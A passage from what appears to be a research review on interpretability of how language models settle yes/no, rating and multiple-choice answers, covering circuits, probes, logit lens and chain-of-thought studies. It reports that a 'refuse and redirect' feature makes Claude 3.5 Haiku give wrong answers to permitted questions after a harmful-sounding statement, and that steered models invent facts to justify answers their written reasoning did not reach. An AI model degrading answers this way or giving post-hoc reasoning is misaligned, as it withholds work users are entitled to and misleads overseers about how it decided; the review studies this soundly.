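3. These two heads write a signal at the final position that differs between true and false comparisons. Patching them closes 0.37 and 0.20 of the gap, while the next head closes only 0.07.
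4. Later neurons turn the signal into an answer. Head 5 contributes most to a neuron in layer 30 that favours "Yes", and head 7 to a neuron in layer 31 that favours "No".

Suppose D is +4 on a true comparison and −4 on a false one. Patching head 5 into the false prompt would then raise D to about −1, and the model would still answer "No". If the two heads' effects were additive, patching both would raise D to about +0.6, just enough for a "Yes". The two heads are therefore a large part of the circuit, but other parts of the model account for much of the gap in D.

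Bhardia and colleagues also steered the model by adding the main direction of each head's output at different strengths. The difference between the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No" changed almost linearly with the strength, and the answer often reversed, which is good evidence that the heads influence the answer. But they did not keep only the circuit and patch everything else, so it is unknown how much of D the traced parts reproduce together.

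The neurons are harder to interpret. The paper gives one direct contribution per neuron (+2.3 for the "Yes" neuron and −2.2 for the "No" neuron) and doesn't report how it differs between true and false comparisons, so part of either figure could be the same in both cases. Four other neurons have scores more than half as large, so the last step probably involves more than two neurons.

If the numbers are spread evenly between 1000 and 9999, a model that compared only the first digits would get about 94% accuracy, because the first digits differ in eight of nine pairs and it could guess on the rest. All six models did better than that, so they must use later digits at least some of the time. The circuit doesn't show how, because the patching results are averages over pairs in which the first digit usually determines the answer.

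The researchers repeated the experiment on the other models:

| Model | Layers | Layer of the top head | Gap closed by the top head | Gap closed by the next head | True and false prompts separate before that layer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 17 | 0.32 | 0.28 | No |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 24 | 0.37 | 0.20 | No |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 22 | 0.33 | 0.17 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 18 | 0.22 | 0.13 | No |
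| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 32 | 15 | 0.23 | 0.09 | Yes, from layer 13 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 42 | 25 | 0.08 | 0.07 | Partly, from layer 18 |

All six models are sensitive to the first digits. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models also share a circuit with one or two main heads, while Llama and Gemma spread the comparison over many components. The scores support this for Gemma, where no head closes more than 0.08 of the gap. They support it less well for Llama, because its top head scores 2.6 times as high as the next one, a larger ratio than in any Qwen model. Llama differs more clearly from the Qwen models in the last column, where true and false prompts separate two layers before its top head.

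That column comes from principal component analysis, which plots vectors along the directions in which they vary most. The researchers looked at only two of these directions, so a signal that accounts for little of the variation would not show up. The lack of separation in Qwen is therefore weak evidence that the top heads create the signal instead of amplifying an earlier one. A classifier trained on the vectors before layer 24 would be a better test.

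In Qwen2.5-3B, the same two heads ranked highest for two-, four- and eight-digit numbers. But every prompt used the sign ">", so whenever the first number was larger, the statement was true and the answer was "Yes". The signal in layer 24 could therefore represent the order of the numbers, the truth of the statement or the answer. Prompts with "<" would at least show whether the signal follows the order of the numbers, because a larger first number would then make the statement false and the answer "No". Other wordings, such as "Is 1923 more than 1987?", would show whether the circuit depends on the symbol.

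A 2023 study by Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found a circuit for "greater than" in GPT-2, a small model. Each prompt said that a war started in a year such as 1923 and stopped after "19", the first two digits of the year it ended, so the model had to complete a later year. However, this only required GPT-2 to favour later years over earlier ones, not to judge whether a statement was true. The differences between Qwen, Llama and Gemma also suggest that other models may not use the same circuit, even for the same task.

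### True heads and False heads

Ni, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs*, found heads in an older chat model, Vicuna-33B, that across several tasks seem to represent whether a statement is true. In one prompt, they state that Sarah is slow, Donna is rational and Steven is selfless, then ask whether one can infer that Steven is altruistic.

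At the second "Steven", heads bring in the earlier information that he is selfless. At "altruistic", other heads find the matching description in the prompt, "selfless", and that it belongs to Steven. Two "True heads" in layer 14 attend from "altruistic" back to "Steven" and respond if the name and description found at one word match those found at the other. Two "False heads", in layers 14 and 15, respond if the pairs differ. For example, they would respond if the question asked whether Steven is reasonable. The True and False heads write their result at "altruistic", a later head carries it to the final position, and an MLP in layer 36 raises the logit of "Yes" or "No".

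To test the heads, Ni and colleagues forced the True heads to attend in the expected way and switched off the False heads whenever the correct answer was "Yes", and did the reverse when it was "No". Accuracy on three tasks rose by 17% in Vicuna-7B, 14% in Vicuna-13B and 6% in Vicuna-33B, which already answered most questions correctly. The gains show that the heads influence the answer, but not that the models could have found it on their own, because the researchers used the correct answer to decide which heads to activate.

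The same True heads also appear when the model completes a sentence instead of answering "Yes" or "No". In those tasks, they respond to a worked example earlier in the prompt. They are therefore unlikely to be just "Yes" heads, a possibility that the number comparisons don't rule out for Qwen.

The evidence is weaker outside Ni and colleagues' own templates. They trained a small classifier on the activations of the four heads on two other datasets, one on whether a sentence follows from another and one of simple true and false statements. The classifier was right 87% of the time on the first and 86% on the second, while Vicuna-33B itself scored 97% and 90%. The heads respond to something related to truth on these datasets, but the researchers did not intervene on the heads there, so the model may not rely on them for its answers.

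Circuits found later in other models have a similar structure. Qwen2.5-3B also has heads that signal whether a statement holds, followed by MLP neurons that push the output towards one of the answers. In Kamath and colleagues' experiment on the colour of a banana, Claude 3.5 Haiku used one set of heads when the colour was right and another when it was wrong. Neither study tested whether its heads respond to true statements in general, so the evidence for the broader claim still comes from the Vicuna results.

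### One judgement in several formats

Models also give yes/no verdicts when they grade texts, a use known as LLM-as-a-judge. Their verdicts can depend on the requested answer format. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

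To find where the formats diverge, the researchers traced two circuits on the same texts, one for ratings from 1 to 5 and one for category labels such as "Yes" and "No". They did this in five open models for five tasks: grammar, whether one sentence follows from another, similarity, the quality of a chatbot's reply and the tone of a review. They call the parts shared by both circuits the Latent Evaluator and the rest Task Formatters.

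When Gemma-3-12B rates the grammar of a sentence, heads in layers 6 to 16 move information between its words. Heads in layers 18 and 19 carry this information to the instruction that follows, and heads in layers 20 to 26 gather it near the end of the prompt. Heads in layers 44 to 47 then pass it to the position where the answer begins. The yes/no circuit lacks this relay in the middle layers. Of the 17 heads in the two circuits, nine belong only to the rating circuit, five only to the yes/no circuit and three to both.

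These three shared heads are in layers 45 to 47, at the end of the model, so the evaluator does not simply finish before the formatters begin. Much of the rest is MLP layers, mostly in the middle and later parts of the models. When Feldhus and colleagues merged the evaluators for three tasks, they got one head and nine MLPs in Qwen2.5-7B, three heads and four MLPs in Gemma-3-12B, and only MLPs in the other three models.

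The rating circuits are small and mostly faithful. The researchers ran a prompt with the opposite judgement, then restored connections between components to their original values, starting with the highest-ranked. In 21 of the 25 model-task combinations, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the original rating. Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million candidate connections on the grammar task. Restoring random connections recovered almost nothing. The main exceptions were Gemma-3-12B on chatbot replies and reviews, where restoring the 200 top-ranked connections also recovered almost nothing.

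To test whether the evaluator carries the same judgement in both formats, the researchers recorded its activations on a text that the model rated highly. They copied them into a yes/no prompt about a text that the model would reject. If the judgement is shared, the answer should change to "Yes" (or "Entailment"). The table gives the percentage of pairs for which it did:

| Model | Grammar | Entailment | Similarity | Chatbot replies | Reviews |
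|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92 | 4 | 5 | 41 | 31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 4 | – | 22 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 15 | 4 | 50 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0 | 1 | 97 | 5 | 1 |

The Qwen2.5-7B results are strong evidence of a shared judgement. The answer became "Yes" and never "5", so the yes/no branch seems to have converted the rating into its own format. But the transfer changed more than half the answers in only 7 of the 24 cells, and a few of the cells are based on very few pairs. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to formatters that are incompatible with the copied activations, although they acknowledge that the evaluator's activations might depend on the format.

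Another of their experiments makes this second explanation more plausible. They computed the average difference in the evaluator's activations between high and low judgements, then added this difference as a direction on other prompts. A direction taken from the grammar task raised Qwen2.5-7B's average rating on the entailment task from 2.75 to 4.94. In tests on Gemma-3-12B, random directions of the same size lowered the rating. But in Qwen2.5-7B, a direction taken from yes/no prompts about similarity lowered the ratings on the similarity task from 2.86 to 2.08. The rating branch was intact and other directions could change its output, so this direction should have worked too if the judgement had the same representation in both formats. Across models, the evidence is therefore better for shared components than for a shared signal.

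The evaluator may also contribute little to answering factual questions such as the one about the whale. Setting all of its components to zero changed accuracy on true-or-false claims by at most six percentage points in four of the models, though it reduced Llama-3.1-8B to chance. On the clinical questions of MMLU, accuracy fell from 78% to 48% in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 20% after removing random components. This comparison is lenient because the random sets could include early MLPs, whose removal probably impairs almost everything the model does.

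To test the effect of wording, the researchers retraced the rating circuits for three tasks with new instructions in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For the top 200 connections, the new circuits overlapped with the originals by 67–75% in Qwen and 54–55% in Gemma. Also renaming labels, such as "Sentence" to "Input", reduced the overlap to 42–56% in Qwen and 42–50% in Gemma. Since random circuits would overlap by 5% or less, much of the structure carries over to new wordings, but some of it depends on the labels. The researchers did not run this test on the yes/no circuits.

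### Features for the format and features for the rating

Feldhus and colleagues also examined transcoder features in the MLP layers of Gemma-3-12B's rating circuits for grammar and similarity. They found two groups of these features near the end of the prompt.

Most of the strongest features were active on every prompt and seem to represent that a number comes next, whatever the rating. One of them, in layer 25, activates on the first digit of numbers in all kinds of text. On the grammar task, features in this group appear up to layer 40. A second group of features changes with the rating. Two of these, in layers 25 and 26, tend to appear with low ratings, and one in layer 47 is among the strongest for ungrammatical sentences but not for grammatical ones.

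These groups show how a model could have many prompt-insensitive features and still give an answer that depends on the content. If the first group raises the logits of all five ratings equally, like the imagined neuron that raises "Yes" and "No" together, it ensures that the model answers with a rating, and the second group determines which rating. If the first group favoured one rating over another, it would produce the kind of leaning that Huang measured.

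We do not know which of these applies to Gemma, because the researchers looked at activations and did not measure how much either group contributes to the logits. They did not ablate any of the features, and they interpreted them by hand. They were also looking for features active on all or most prompts, so the size of the first group may partly reflect what they searched for. They analysed only ratings, so the finding that constant features dominate the list may not hold for yes/no answers.

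The features in the second group may not represent grammar either. In ordinary text, the ones in layers 25 and 26 also activate on dates, counts and list items, and the one in layer 47 activates on the numbers 1 to 3. They look more like features for small numbers than for grammatical mistakes. Their activity depends on the content of the prompt, but the model probably judges the grammar earlier.

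### Choosing between labelled options

Multiple-choice questions add a step, because the model has to find the right option and then give its letter. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) studied this in three open models in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*. Their four-option questions came from two standard benchmarks and a simple task of their own, with questions like "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?"

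Researchers moved the correct option to a different position, which changed the answer from "A" to "B", for example, and patched the state at the final position from one version of the prompt into the other. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, copying the state after layer 24 was enough to change the answer. A single head in that layer caused most of this effect. In layers 26, 27 and 29, one to four attention heads per layer then raised the logit of the chosen letter above the others. The MLPs mainly raised the logits of all four letters together.

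This division of work resembles the one suggested by the transcoder features in Gemma-3-12B, but the evidence here is stronger because Wiegreffe and colleagues measured the contributions to the logits. The MLPs had large effects on each letter's logit and almost none on the differences between the letters' logits.

The main layers in each model were the same for all three datasets, so the selection of a letter does not seem to depend on the subject, though it depends somewhat on the symbols. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X instead of A to D, Olmo's intermediate layers first favoured A to D, even though these were not options, and the model switched to the correct letter only at layer 29. With the numbers 1 to 4, the intermediate layers did not favour A to D in this way. The experiments covered only the models that did best on the format, and only questions that they answered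 correctly, so the results may not describe how a model arrives at a wrong answer.

An earlier study by Lieberum and colleagues (2023) found "correct letter heads" in a much larger model, Chinchilla-70B, using only MMLU. These heads worked less reliably for letters other than A to D. The experiments on Olmo and the other models confirmed, across more models and tasks, that a few heads are responsible for much of the model's choice of answer. They did not show how the heads recognise the correct option.

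### When a harmful purpose changes the chosen option

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) later used attention attribution to explain part of the mechanism. It reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that mark the text of the correct option and others, at the position where the answer begins, that indicate that a multiple-choice answer is needed. When an attention head compares these positions, the two kinds of feature together raise its attention to the correct option. The head then copies that option's letter to the end of the prompt.

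In the note, the researchers study how added text disrupts this process. They wrote 129 two-option questions, all of which the model answered correctly. They then put a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer. Accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the rate expected from guessing.

The "correct answer" features remained more active on the correct option in about 93% of cases, so the added text does not usually seem to change which option the model represents as correct. The heads themselves often attended to the wrong option, so it is also unlikely that they still find the right letter and a later layer reverses it.

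The researchers traced the change to a feature they call "refuse and redirect". In other text, it activates when the assistant identifies a harmful request and offers an alternative. When it is active at the answer position, the heads attend less to text with features for harmful content. Suppose the usual matching gives the correct option an attention score of 3 and the wrong option 1. If the correct option is the more harmful one, the new interaction might subtract 3 from its score and 0.5 from the other's. The scores are then 0 and 0.5, so the head copies the wrong letter.

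Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93%. Suppressing it only in the query input to some middle-layer attention heads, which determines what information they look for, had the same effect. This is strong evidence that the feature causes most of the wrong answers. The account of the harm features is less complete. Suppressing the identified harm feature on the correct option did not reliably restore the answer, but strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Anthropic suggests that harm detection may be spread over more features and layers, and asks readers to treat the results as preliminary.

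The intervention tests cover only this set of questions. The note also reports similar interactions between features on prompts where users describe medical symptoms or ask for help with a fake invoice, and the model avoids giving what they asked for. The base model, before the training that turned it into an assistant, answered all 129 questions correctly even with the harmful statements. The researchers don't know whether the later training created the mechanism or extended an existing one.

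The model may represent the right answer here even when it gives the wrong one. The attention scores for the two options end up close together, and either can be higher. Accuracy is 48.1%, whereas it would be near zero if the model consistently picked the wrong option.

The "refuse and redirect" feature is also hard to class as either constant or content-sensitive. It was consistently active across the harmful prompts, so it would probably be classed as prompt-insensitive by anyone who measured only its activation on this dataset. But its effect on a head's attention depends on which option contains harmful content, so the same activation level can push the answer towards "A" on one question and "B" on another.

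## At which layers the answer is settled

In Qwen2.5-3B, the attention heads that matter most for comparing two numbers are in layer 24 of 36. This might suggest that the model settles the answer there and that early features matter little, which would count against the pattern hypothesis. But "the layer where the answer is settled" can mean three different things:

- the first layer at which a probe can read the answer from the internal state
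- the first layer at which changing the state changes the answer
- the layers whose features have the most influence on D

Different methods can place the answer at widely separated layers of the same model. In a hypothetical 32-layer model, an MLP in layer 3 writes "mammal" at the "whale" position. Heads in layers 12 and 16 each copy it to the colon, which causes an MLP in layer 28 to lower D by 2.5. A probe at the colon can read the answer from layer 12 onward. Replacing the state at the colon with the one from the trout prompt has its full effect only from layer 16, because the layer-16 head restores "mammal" after any earlier replacement. Direct attribution assigns the whole −2.5 to layer 28, while an attribution graph would trace it back to layer 3.

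The effect of replacing the state also depends on the token position. At "whale", replacement has its full effect from layer 3 to layer 11 and none from layer 16 on, by which point both heads have copied the information. At the colon, replacing the whole state after the last layer always has its full effect, because the logits depend only on that state. The informative result there is therefore the earliest layer at which replacement has its full effect.

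An answer that a probe can read may also have no effect on the output. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split a truthfulness probe for Gemma-2-9B into sparse autoencoder features. Ablating features that both the probe and the model relied on changed the output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones. Conversely, in image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that patching middle-layer states changed the answer even though probes could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could easily read the count from the states at the objects' positions, but patching those states didn't change the answer.

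### Several layers in one model

In *For What Reason?*, Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026) used all three approaches on LLaMA-3-8B, which has 32 layers. The model had to choose between "able" and "unable" in sentences such as "Lena studied hard, yet she was ... to pass the exam". Replacing "yet" with "so" reverses the correct answer, as does negating the verb.

| Measurement | Layers |
|---|---|
| Probes read the answer at "so" or "yet" | Two heads in layer 3 almost perfectly, many heads in layers 8–16 |
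| Probes read the answer at the final token | Most heads after layer 11, several almost perfectly in layers 13–14 |
| Patching at "so" or "yet" changes the answer | Early to middle layers |
| Patching at the final token changes the answer | Around layer 15 |
| Attention output favours "unable" whatever the correct answer | 2, 3, 8, 10 and 12 |
| Attention output mostly favours "able" | 6, 7, 15 and 22 |

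The layer 3 result may only show that a probe at that position can identify the word "so" or "yet", since the conjunction alone determines the answer when the verb is positive and not negated.

The layers that favour "unable" nearly fit the pattern hypothesis, because they are all in the first half of the network and push the same way regardless of the correct answer. But other layers push towards "able", and the model performed well on the task (an F1 score of 0.96 without examples), so the push towards "unable" cannot determine most of its answers. The layers' contributions are also not all constant. In layer 3, the contributions to correct "able" answers fell into two clusters, one for sentences with "so" and one for negated sentences with "yet".

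### An abrupt onset at the final position

Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, followed the answer through four open models using 2,256 facts about countries, cities, languages and sports. One question was "What country is Aníbal Ponce a citizen of?" At each layer, Rana computed a centroid for each of 62 possible answers by averaging the final-position states of the training questions to which the model gave that answer. Readability is the share of test questions whose state is closest to the centroid of the answer the model went on to give.

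In every model, readability stayed low for the first half to two thirds of the network and then jumped within a single layer:

| Model | Layers | Onset layer | Readability one layer earlier | Readability at onset | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 15 | 32% | 71% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 20 | 28% | 67% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 26 | 35% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 10 | 35% | 74% | 86% |

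Before the onset, readability was 20–55%, compared with 6–8% when the answers were shuffled and 11–18% when the answer was predicted from the question's spelling alone. The early layers therefore contain a weak trace of the answer, perhaps from what the model associates with the name.

The centroids do not depend much on the question. In the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a country's centroid from one type of question, such as questions about people, identified the same country in other types, such as questions about films, 91% of the time. Rewording the questions made no difference, and neither did removing the output directions of all the answer words. Rana acknowledges that the centroid could still be an earlier form of the plan to output a particular word.

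To test whether the model uses the centroids, Rana took questions that it had answered wrongly and moved the state at one layer from the wrong answer's centroid towards the right one's:

h' = h + (c_right − c_given).

Before the onset, this move corrected at most 1% of the answers. At 90% of the network's depth, it corrected between 83% (Llama-3.2-1B) and 97% (Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B), while random moves of the same size corrected 2–4%.

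Moves are larger in later layers because the centroids are further apart there, but this difference in size does not explain why the early moves fail. In Llama-3.2-1B, a move equal to 17% of the state's typical length corrected 36% of the answers at the onset layer and at most 2% at earlier layers. Even a move equal to 44% of that length corrected no more than 4% at earlier layers. The large late moves are weaker evidence that the model uses the centroids, because they may determine the output almost directly.

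These experiments changed only the final position of the prompt. Rana suggests that the answer arrives there at the onset and overwrites anything added earlier, but did not test this. If so, earlier layers may already have computed much of the answer at the name's position. The failure of early moves is therefore not evidence that early features have little influence.

It is unclear how well the abrupt onset carries over to yes/no questions. Readability jumped by 41–52 percentage points for countries, cities and languages, which are all names, but by 7–19 points for sports, the only answers that are not names. But in the three larger models, the onset is within two layers of the top head that Bhardia and colleagues found for number comparisons in the same or a closely related model. Bhattacharyya and Wein's patching result for LLaMA-3-8B was also around layer 15. This agreement is suggestive,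 though it covers only a few models and the studies measured different things.

In an earlier study, *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark proposed that a model's internal states start to align with output words in the second half of the network. They also found that deleting a layer or swapping two neighbouring ones left models with 72–95% of their accuracy. An answer can therefore become readable at one layer without depending entirely on that layer.

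### Influence that starts with single words

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) looks for the features that make a concept readable by a probe. It builds attribution graphs from transcoder features, but traces back from a probe's score instead of a logit. The score is S = θ · x, where x is the residual stream and θ is the direction the probe has learned.

In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, two features in the first layer explain much of the toxicity score. One activates on insults about people's intelligence and the other on slurs and strong swear words. Yet the score rises most steeply at layer 22. Toxicity therefore depends on early features but becomes much easier to read near the end.

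The truthfulness score rises most steeply at layer 14, and the features behind it are sparse and mostly in middle layers. One feature in layer 9 activates on place names and helps the probe detect false statements such as "The Capital of France is Berlin". But the true version also contains place names, so this feature alone cannot distinguish the two. It may reflect the kinds of false statement in the dataset. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the truthfulness score rises most steeply at layer 1.

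Palit and colleagues then compared each probe's graph with an ordinary graph for the next token and ablated different sets of features in Gemma-2-2B:

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the next token's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
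| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

The features that make toxicity readable can be largely separate from those that determine the next token. But the model was only continuing a text, so the next token did not have to depend on whether the text was toxic or true. If the prompt asked "Is this statement true?", more of the features would presumably appear in both graphs. The results show that a concept can be readable without affecting the output, but not how often this happens when the question is about that concept.

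### Shallow attribution in a diffusion model

Diffusion language models complicate the question because their answers develop over several passes. They start with masked tokens and fill them in over many denoising steps, each of which runs through all the layers. Every position can use information from both sides, not only from earlier positions as in an ordinary model.

Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, studied a small model of this type with 24 layers and 355 million parameters. They fine-tuned it to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. To measure how much each prompt token contributed at each layer and step, they used integrated gradients between the state with the prompt masked and the state with the prompt visible. The contributions over all positions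 satisfy

Σ s_i = F(prompt visible) − F(prompt masked),

where F measures the model's confidence in the answer it is producing.

In one example with the word "channel", the two occurrences of that word and the content words around them had the highest scores, and the template had scores near zero. The scores were largest in the early layers. "France", from "the channel between France and England", counted against a "Yes" in the earliest layers but in favour of it from the middle layers. The researchers chose this example by hand because it was clear. Over the test set, the average layer, weighted by the size of the prompt tokens' contributions, was about 7 for both "Yes" and "No".

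This seems to support early influence and fits the idea that the model uses the words that decide the case, but the average includes only contributions at the prompt's positions. Near the end of the network, most of these positions can no longer affect the answer, so their contributions must shrink as information moves to the answer's position. A model that picked up the relevant words early and compared them much later would also have a low average.

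Low scores for the template are also weak evidence against a constant bias towards "Yes". If the model already favours "Yes" when the prompt is masked, the subtraction removes that bias before any token gets a score. The model answered "Yes" to more than three quarters of the questions, although the correct answer was "No" for half of them. It was right on 91% of the questions whose correct answer was "Yes" and 36% of those whose correct answer was "No".

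The leaning was visible over the denoising steps instead. When the model answered "Yes", the probability of that answer was usually high from the first step, but for "No" answers it started just above one half. Aswal and Hudelot conclude that differences in depth probably do not explain the leaning. They treat their attributions as hypotheses that still need intervention tests. It is unknown whether the pattern holds in larger diffusion models or in ordinary ones.

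### Intuitive answers that lead and are later overturned

In an ordinary model, one answer can lead in the middle layers and another at the end. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025) studied this in 18 language models with 124 million to 405 billion parameters. Some questions had a tempting wrong answer, such as Chicago for the capital of Illinois (which is Springfield) or "fish" for the category of a whale. Others had no obvious competitor.

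They read the state at each layer by applying the model's final rescaling and unembedding matrix to it, a method known as the logit lens. For layer ℓ, they computed

Δ_ℓ = log p_ℓ(correct) − log p_ℓ(intuitive),

which is negative when the intuitive answer leads. Two measures summarise how Δ changes over the layers:

- *Change of mind* is how far the model moves back from its strongest preference for the intuitive answer. If m is the lowest value of Δ, the measure is min(0, Δ_final) − m when m is negative and zero otherwise.
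- *Time to decision* is the layer from which the correct answer stays ahead. The published formula takes the last such layer, which is presumably a slip, because that would always be the final one.

If Δ is −1, −3, −0.5 and +2 at layers 1 to 4 of a four-layer model, the change of mind is 3 and the time to decision is layer 4. If the final value were −1 instead, the change of mind would be 2, because the intuitive answer would still be ahead.

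Both measures were generally higher for questions with a tempting wrong answer, except that change of mind was not higher for the questions about gender stereotypes or the syllogisms. The syllogisms are the closest to yes/no questions, since the answer is "valid" or "invalid".

The favoured answer changed most between layers in medium-sized models. On the questions about capitals with an intuitive but wrong answer, OLMo-2 13B tended to favour that answer in its middle layers and the correct one later. GPT-2 favoured the intuitive answer throughout and Llama-3.1 405B favoured the correct one throughout, so not all transformers favour the intuitive answer in their earlier layers.

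Hu and colleagues also compared the models with people. For the capitals, participants either chose between two options or typed the answer while the researchers recorded their keystrokes. For the animal categories, the researchers used existing data on response times and mouse movements. If someone moves the mouse towards "fish" before clicking on "mammal", the path curves, which suggests that the wrong answer was competing with the right one.

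The researchers predicted these human measures from the models' final outputs, then added measures of how the outputs changed over the layers. The added measures often improved the predictions, though the relationship was weak for many combinations of model and human measure. Larger models were not always better predictors, and on the animal categories they were worse. The correlations suggest that similar questions are difficult for people and models, but they are weak evidence that both reach answers in the same way.

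The logit lens can also misread early states, which may represent an answer along different directions from those used for the final output. A version trained to correct for this gave similar results on the models where it was available. However, the experiments only read the states and did not test whether they affect the output. In Rana's experiments, moving the final position's state before the onset almost never produced the right answer, so an intuitive answer that can be read that early may have little effect on the output.

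The right answer can also rank near the top when a model gives a wrong one. Rana looked at questions that the models answered wrongly but got right in a multiple-choice version. At the onset layer, the right answer's centroid was typically the closest or second closest to the state for these questions, and typically fourth to eighth closest for the other questions the models got wrong.

### Answers fixed before the written reasoning

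A model that writes out its reasoning runs through all its layers once for every token, so the answer could be settled before the reasoning begins. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this with five open models and four types of two-way question. One question was whether the sentence "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is plausible. The models had to answer "(A)" or "(B)", and the researchers randomised which letter meant "yes".

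Subtracting the average state for "no" answers from the average for "yes" answers, both taken at the last token before the reasoning, gives a direction. The table shows how well this direction predicted the model's eventual answer to new questions. The scores are AUCs, the probability that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Task | AUC, all five models | AUC, Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 9B accuracy without reasoning | With reasoning |
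|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 | 87% | 88% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 | 90% | 89% |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 0.81–0.96 | 0.96 | 78% | 89% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0.88 | 65% | 90% |

The answer was easiest to predict on tasks where reasoning hardly improved accuracy. This makes sense if the model can answer those questions in a single pass but needs to write out the steps for many of the deductions.

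Predicting an answer early does not show that the reasoning was unnecessary, because the reasoning might independently reach the same answer. Removing the reasoning tests this more directly. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning behind correct answers with "...", at most 20% of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The largest exception was Gemma 2 9B on sports, where 52% changed. Misleading reasoning had a stronger effect, changing more than half of the answers about anachronisms in every model. Text that the model reads later can therefore change an answer that was predictable early on.

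They also added the "yes" or "no" direction to the state while the model wrote its reasoning. This often reversed the answer, and more often than adding random directions of the same size did, especially in the two largest models. Some models then invented facts to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In a model trained specifically for reasoning, the answers rarely changed. The experiment is good evidence that the direction affects the answer. It is weaker evidence that the initial state had already fixed the answer, because the researchers changed the state at every token of the reasoning, not just before it began.

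*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) found a similar early signal in two reasoning models that had to decide whether to call an external tool. Linear probes applied before the first reasoning token predicted the decision with over 90% accuracy in all four model-benchmark combinations. Their accuracy fell during the reasoning.

Probes applied during the reasoning may detect the next word instead of the final answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on artificial puzzles with several candidate answers. They probed the token just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, using only cases where it had not yet named the right one and later answered correctly. In Qwen3.5-4B, a probe for the next candidate was right 97% of the time, compared with 23% for guessing. A probe for the final answer was right 22% of the time, close to the 19%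 for guessing. The final answer became easy to read only just before the model wrote it in the conclusion. Accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before that point and 86% one token before it.

This objection applies less to Cox and colleagues' probes, because the model was about to start reasoning rather than name an answer. The tasks also differ. Without written reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B did no better than guessing on the puzzles, so it probably had no early answer for a probe to find. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice exam questions, the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. But they had changed the model and the probe as well as the task, so they could not tell which change was responsible. Their attempts to intervene on the states also failed their own checks.

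## Whether the features behind a verdict carry the concept it is about

A model can judge an action from the wording of its description without using any representation of right and wrong. Words such as "axe" and "death" may favour one answer only because they often appear near it. Moral and legal verdicts are useful for studying this because the description rarely names the property being judged, so the model usually can't find the answer by matching a word in the question to a word in the text.

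For such a verdict to be concept-based, the model must both represent the concept and use it. Suppose that v is a direction in the residual stream x at some layer. Then

- v represents the concept if v · x is reliably higher in cases where the concept applies, and
- the model uses v if changing v · x, and nothing else, changes D.

Probes test whether a model represents a concept, but it takes an intervention to test whether the model uses that concept to answer. For example, a model may represent that an action was unjustified, since this helps it predict how a story continues, but answer questions about the action without using that information.

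### Neurons with ethical descriptions

*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examines which neurons become active when that model responds to 54 moral prompts in four groups. The 17 prompts in the first group are classic dilemmas, policy questions and questions about ethics itself. In the six prompts of the second group, the model plays a role, such as a surgeon who could implant false memories in a dying child. The last two groups are versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people by causing the death of one. One group has 15 prompts that vary the means of diverting the trolley (a lever or a bribe, for example), and the other has 16 that vary the people by faith, age, kinship and so on. The model wrote a full response to each prompt instead of a single-token answer.

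The neuron descriptions come from Transluce, an interpretability platform. A language model writes candidate descriptions of each neuron from the texts that activate that neuron most, and the platform keeps the description that best predicts the neuron's activations. Dasdan and colleagues counted a neuron as ethical if its description contained a word from a fixed list, such as "moral", "harm" or "duty". They then excluded 88 neurons whose descriptions used these words in an unrelated sense. Language models helped to build both the word list and the list of exclusions, and no independent human coders checked the result.

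Transluce ranks the neurons by dividing each one's activation by a value that the neuron exceeds on roughly 1 in 100,000 tokens. A highly ranked neuron is therefore much more active than usual. The lists typically contained 21,000 to 50,000 neurons per prompt.

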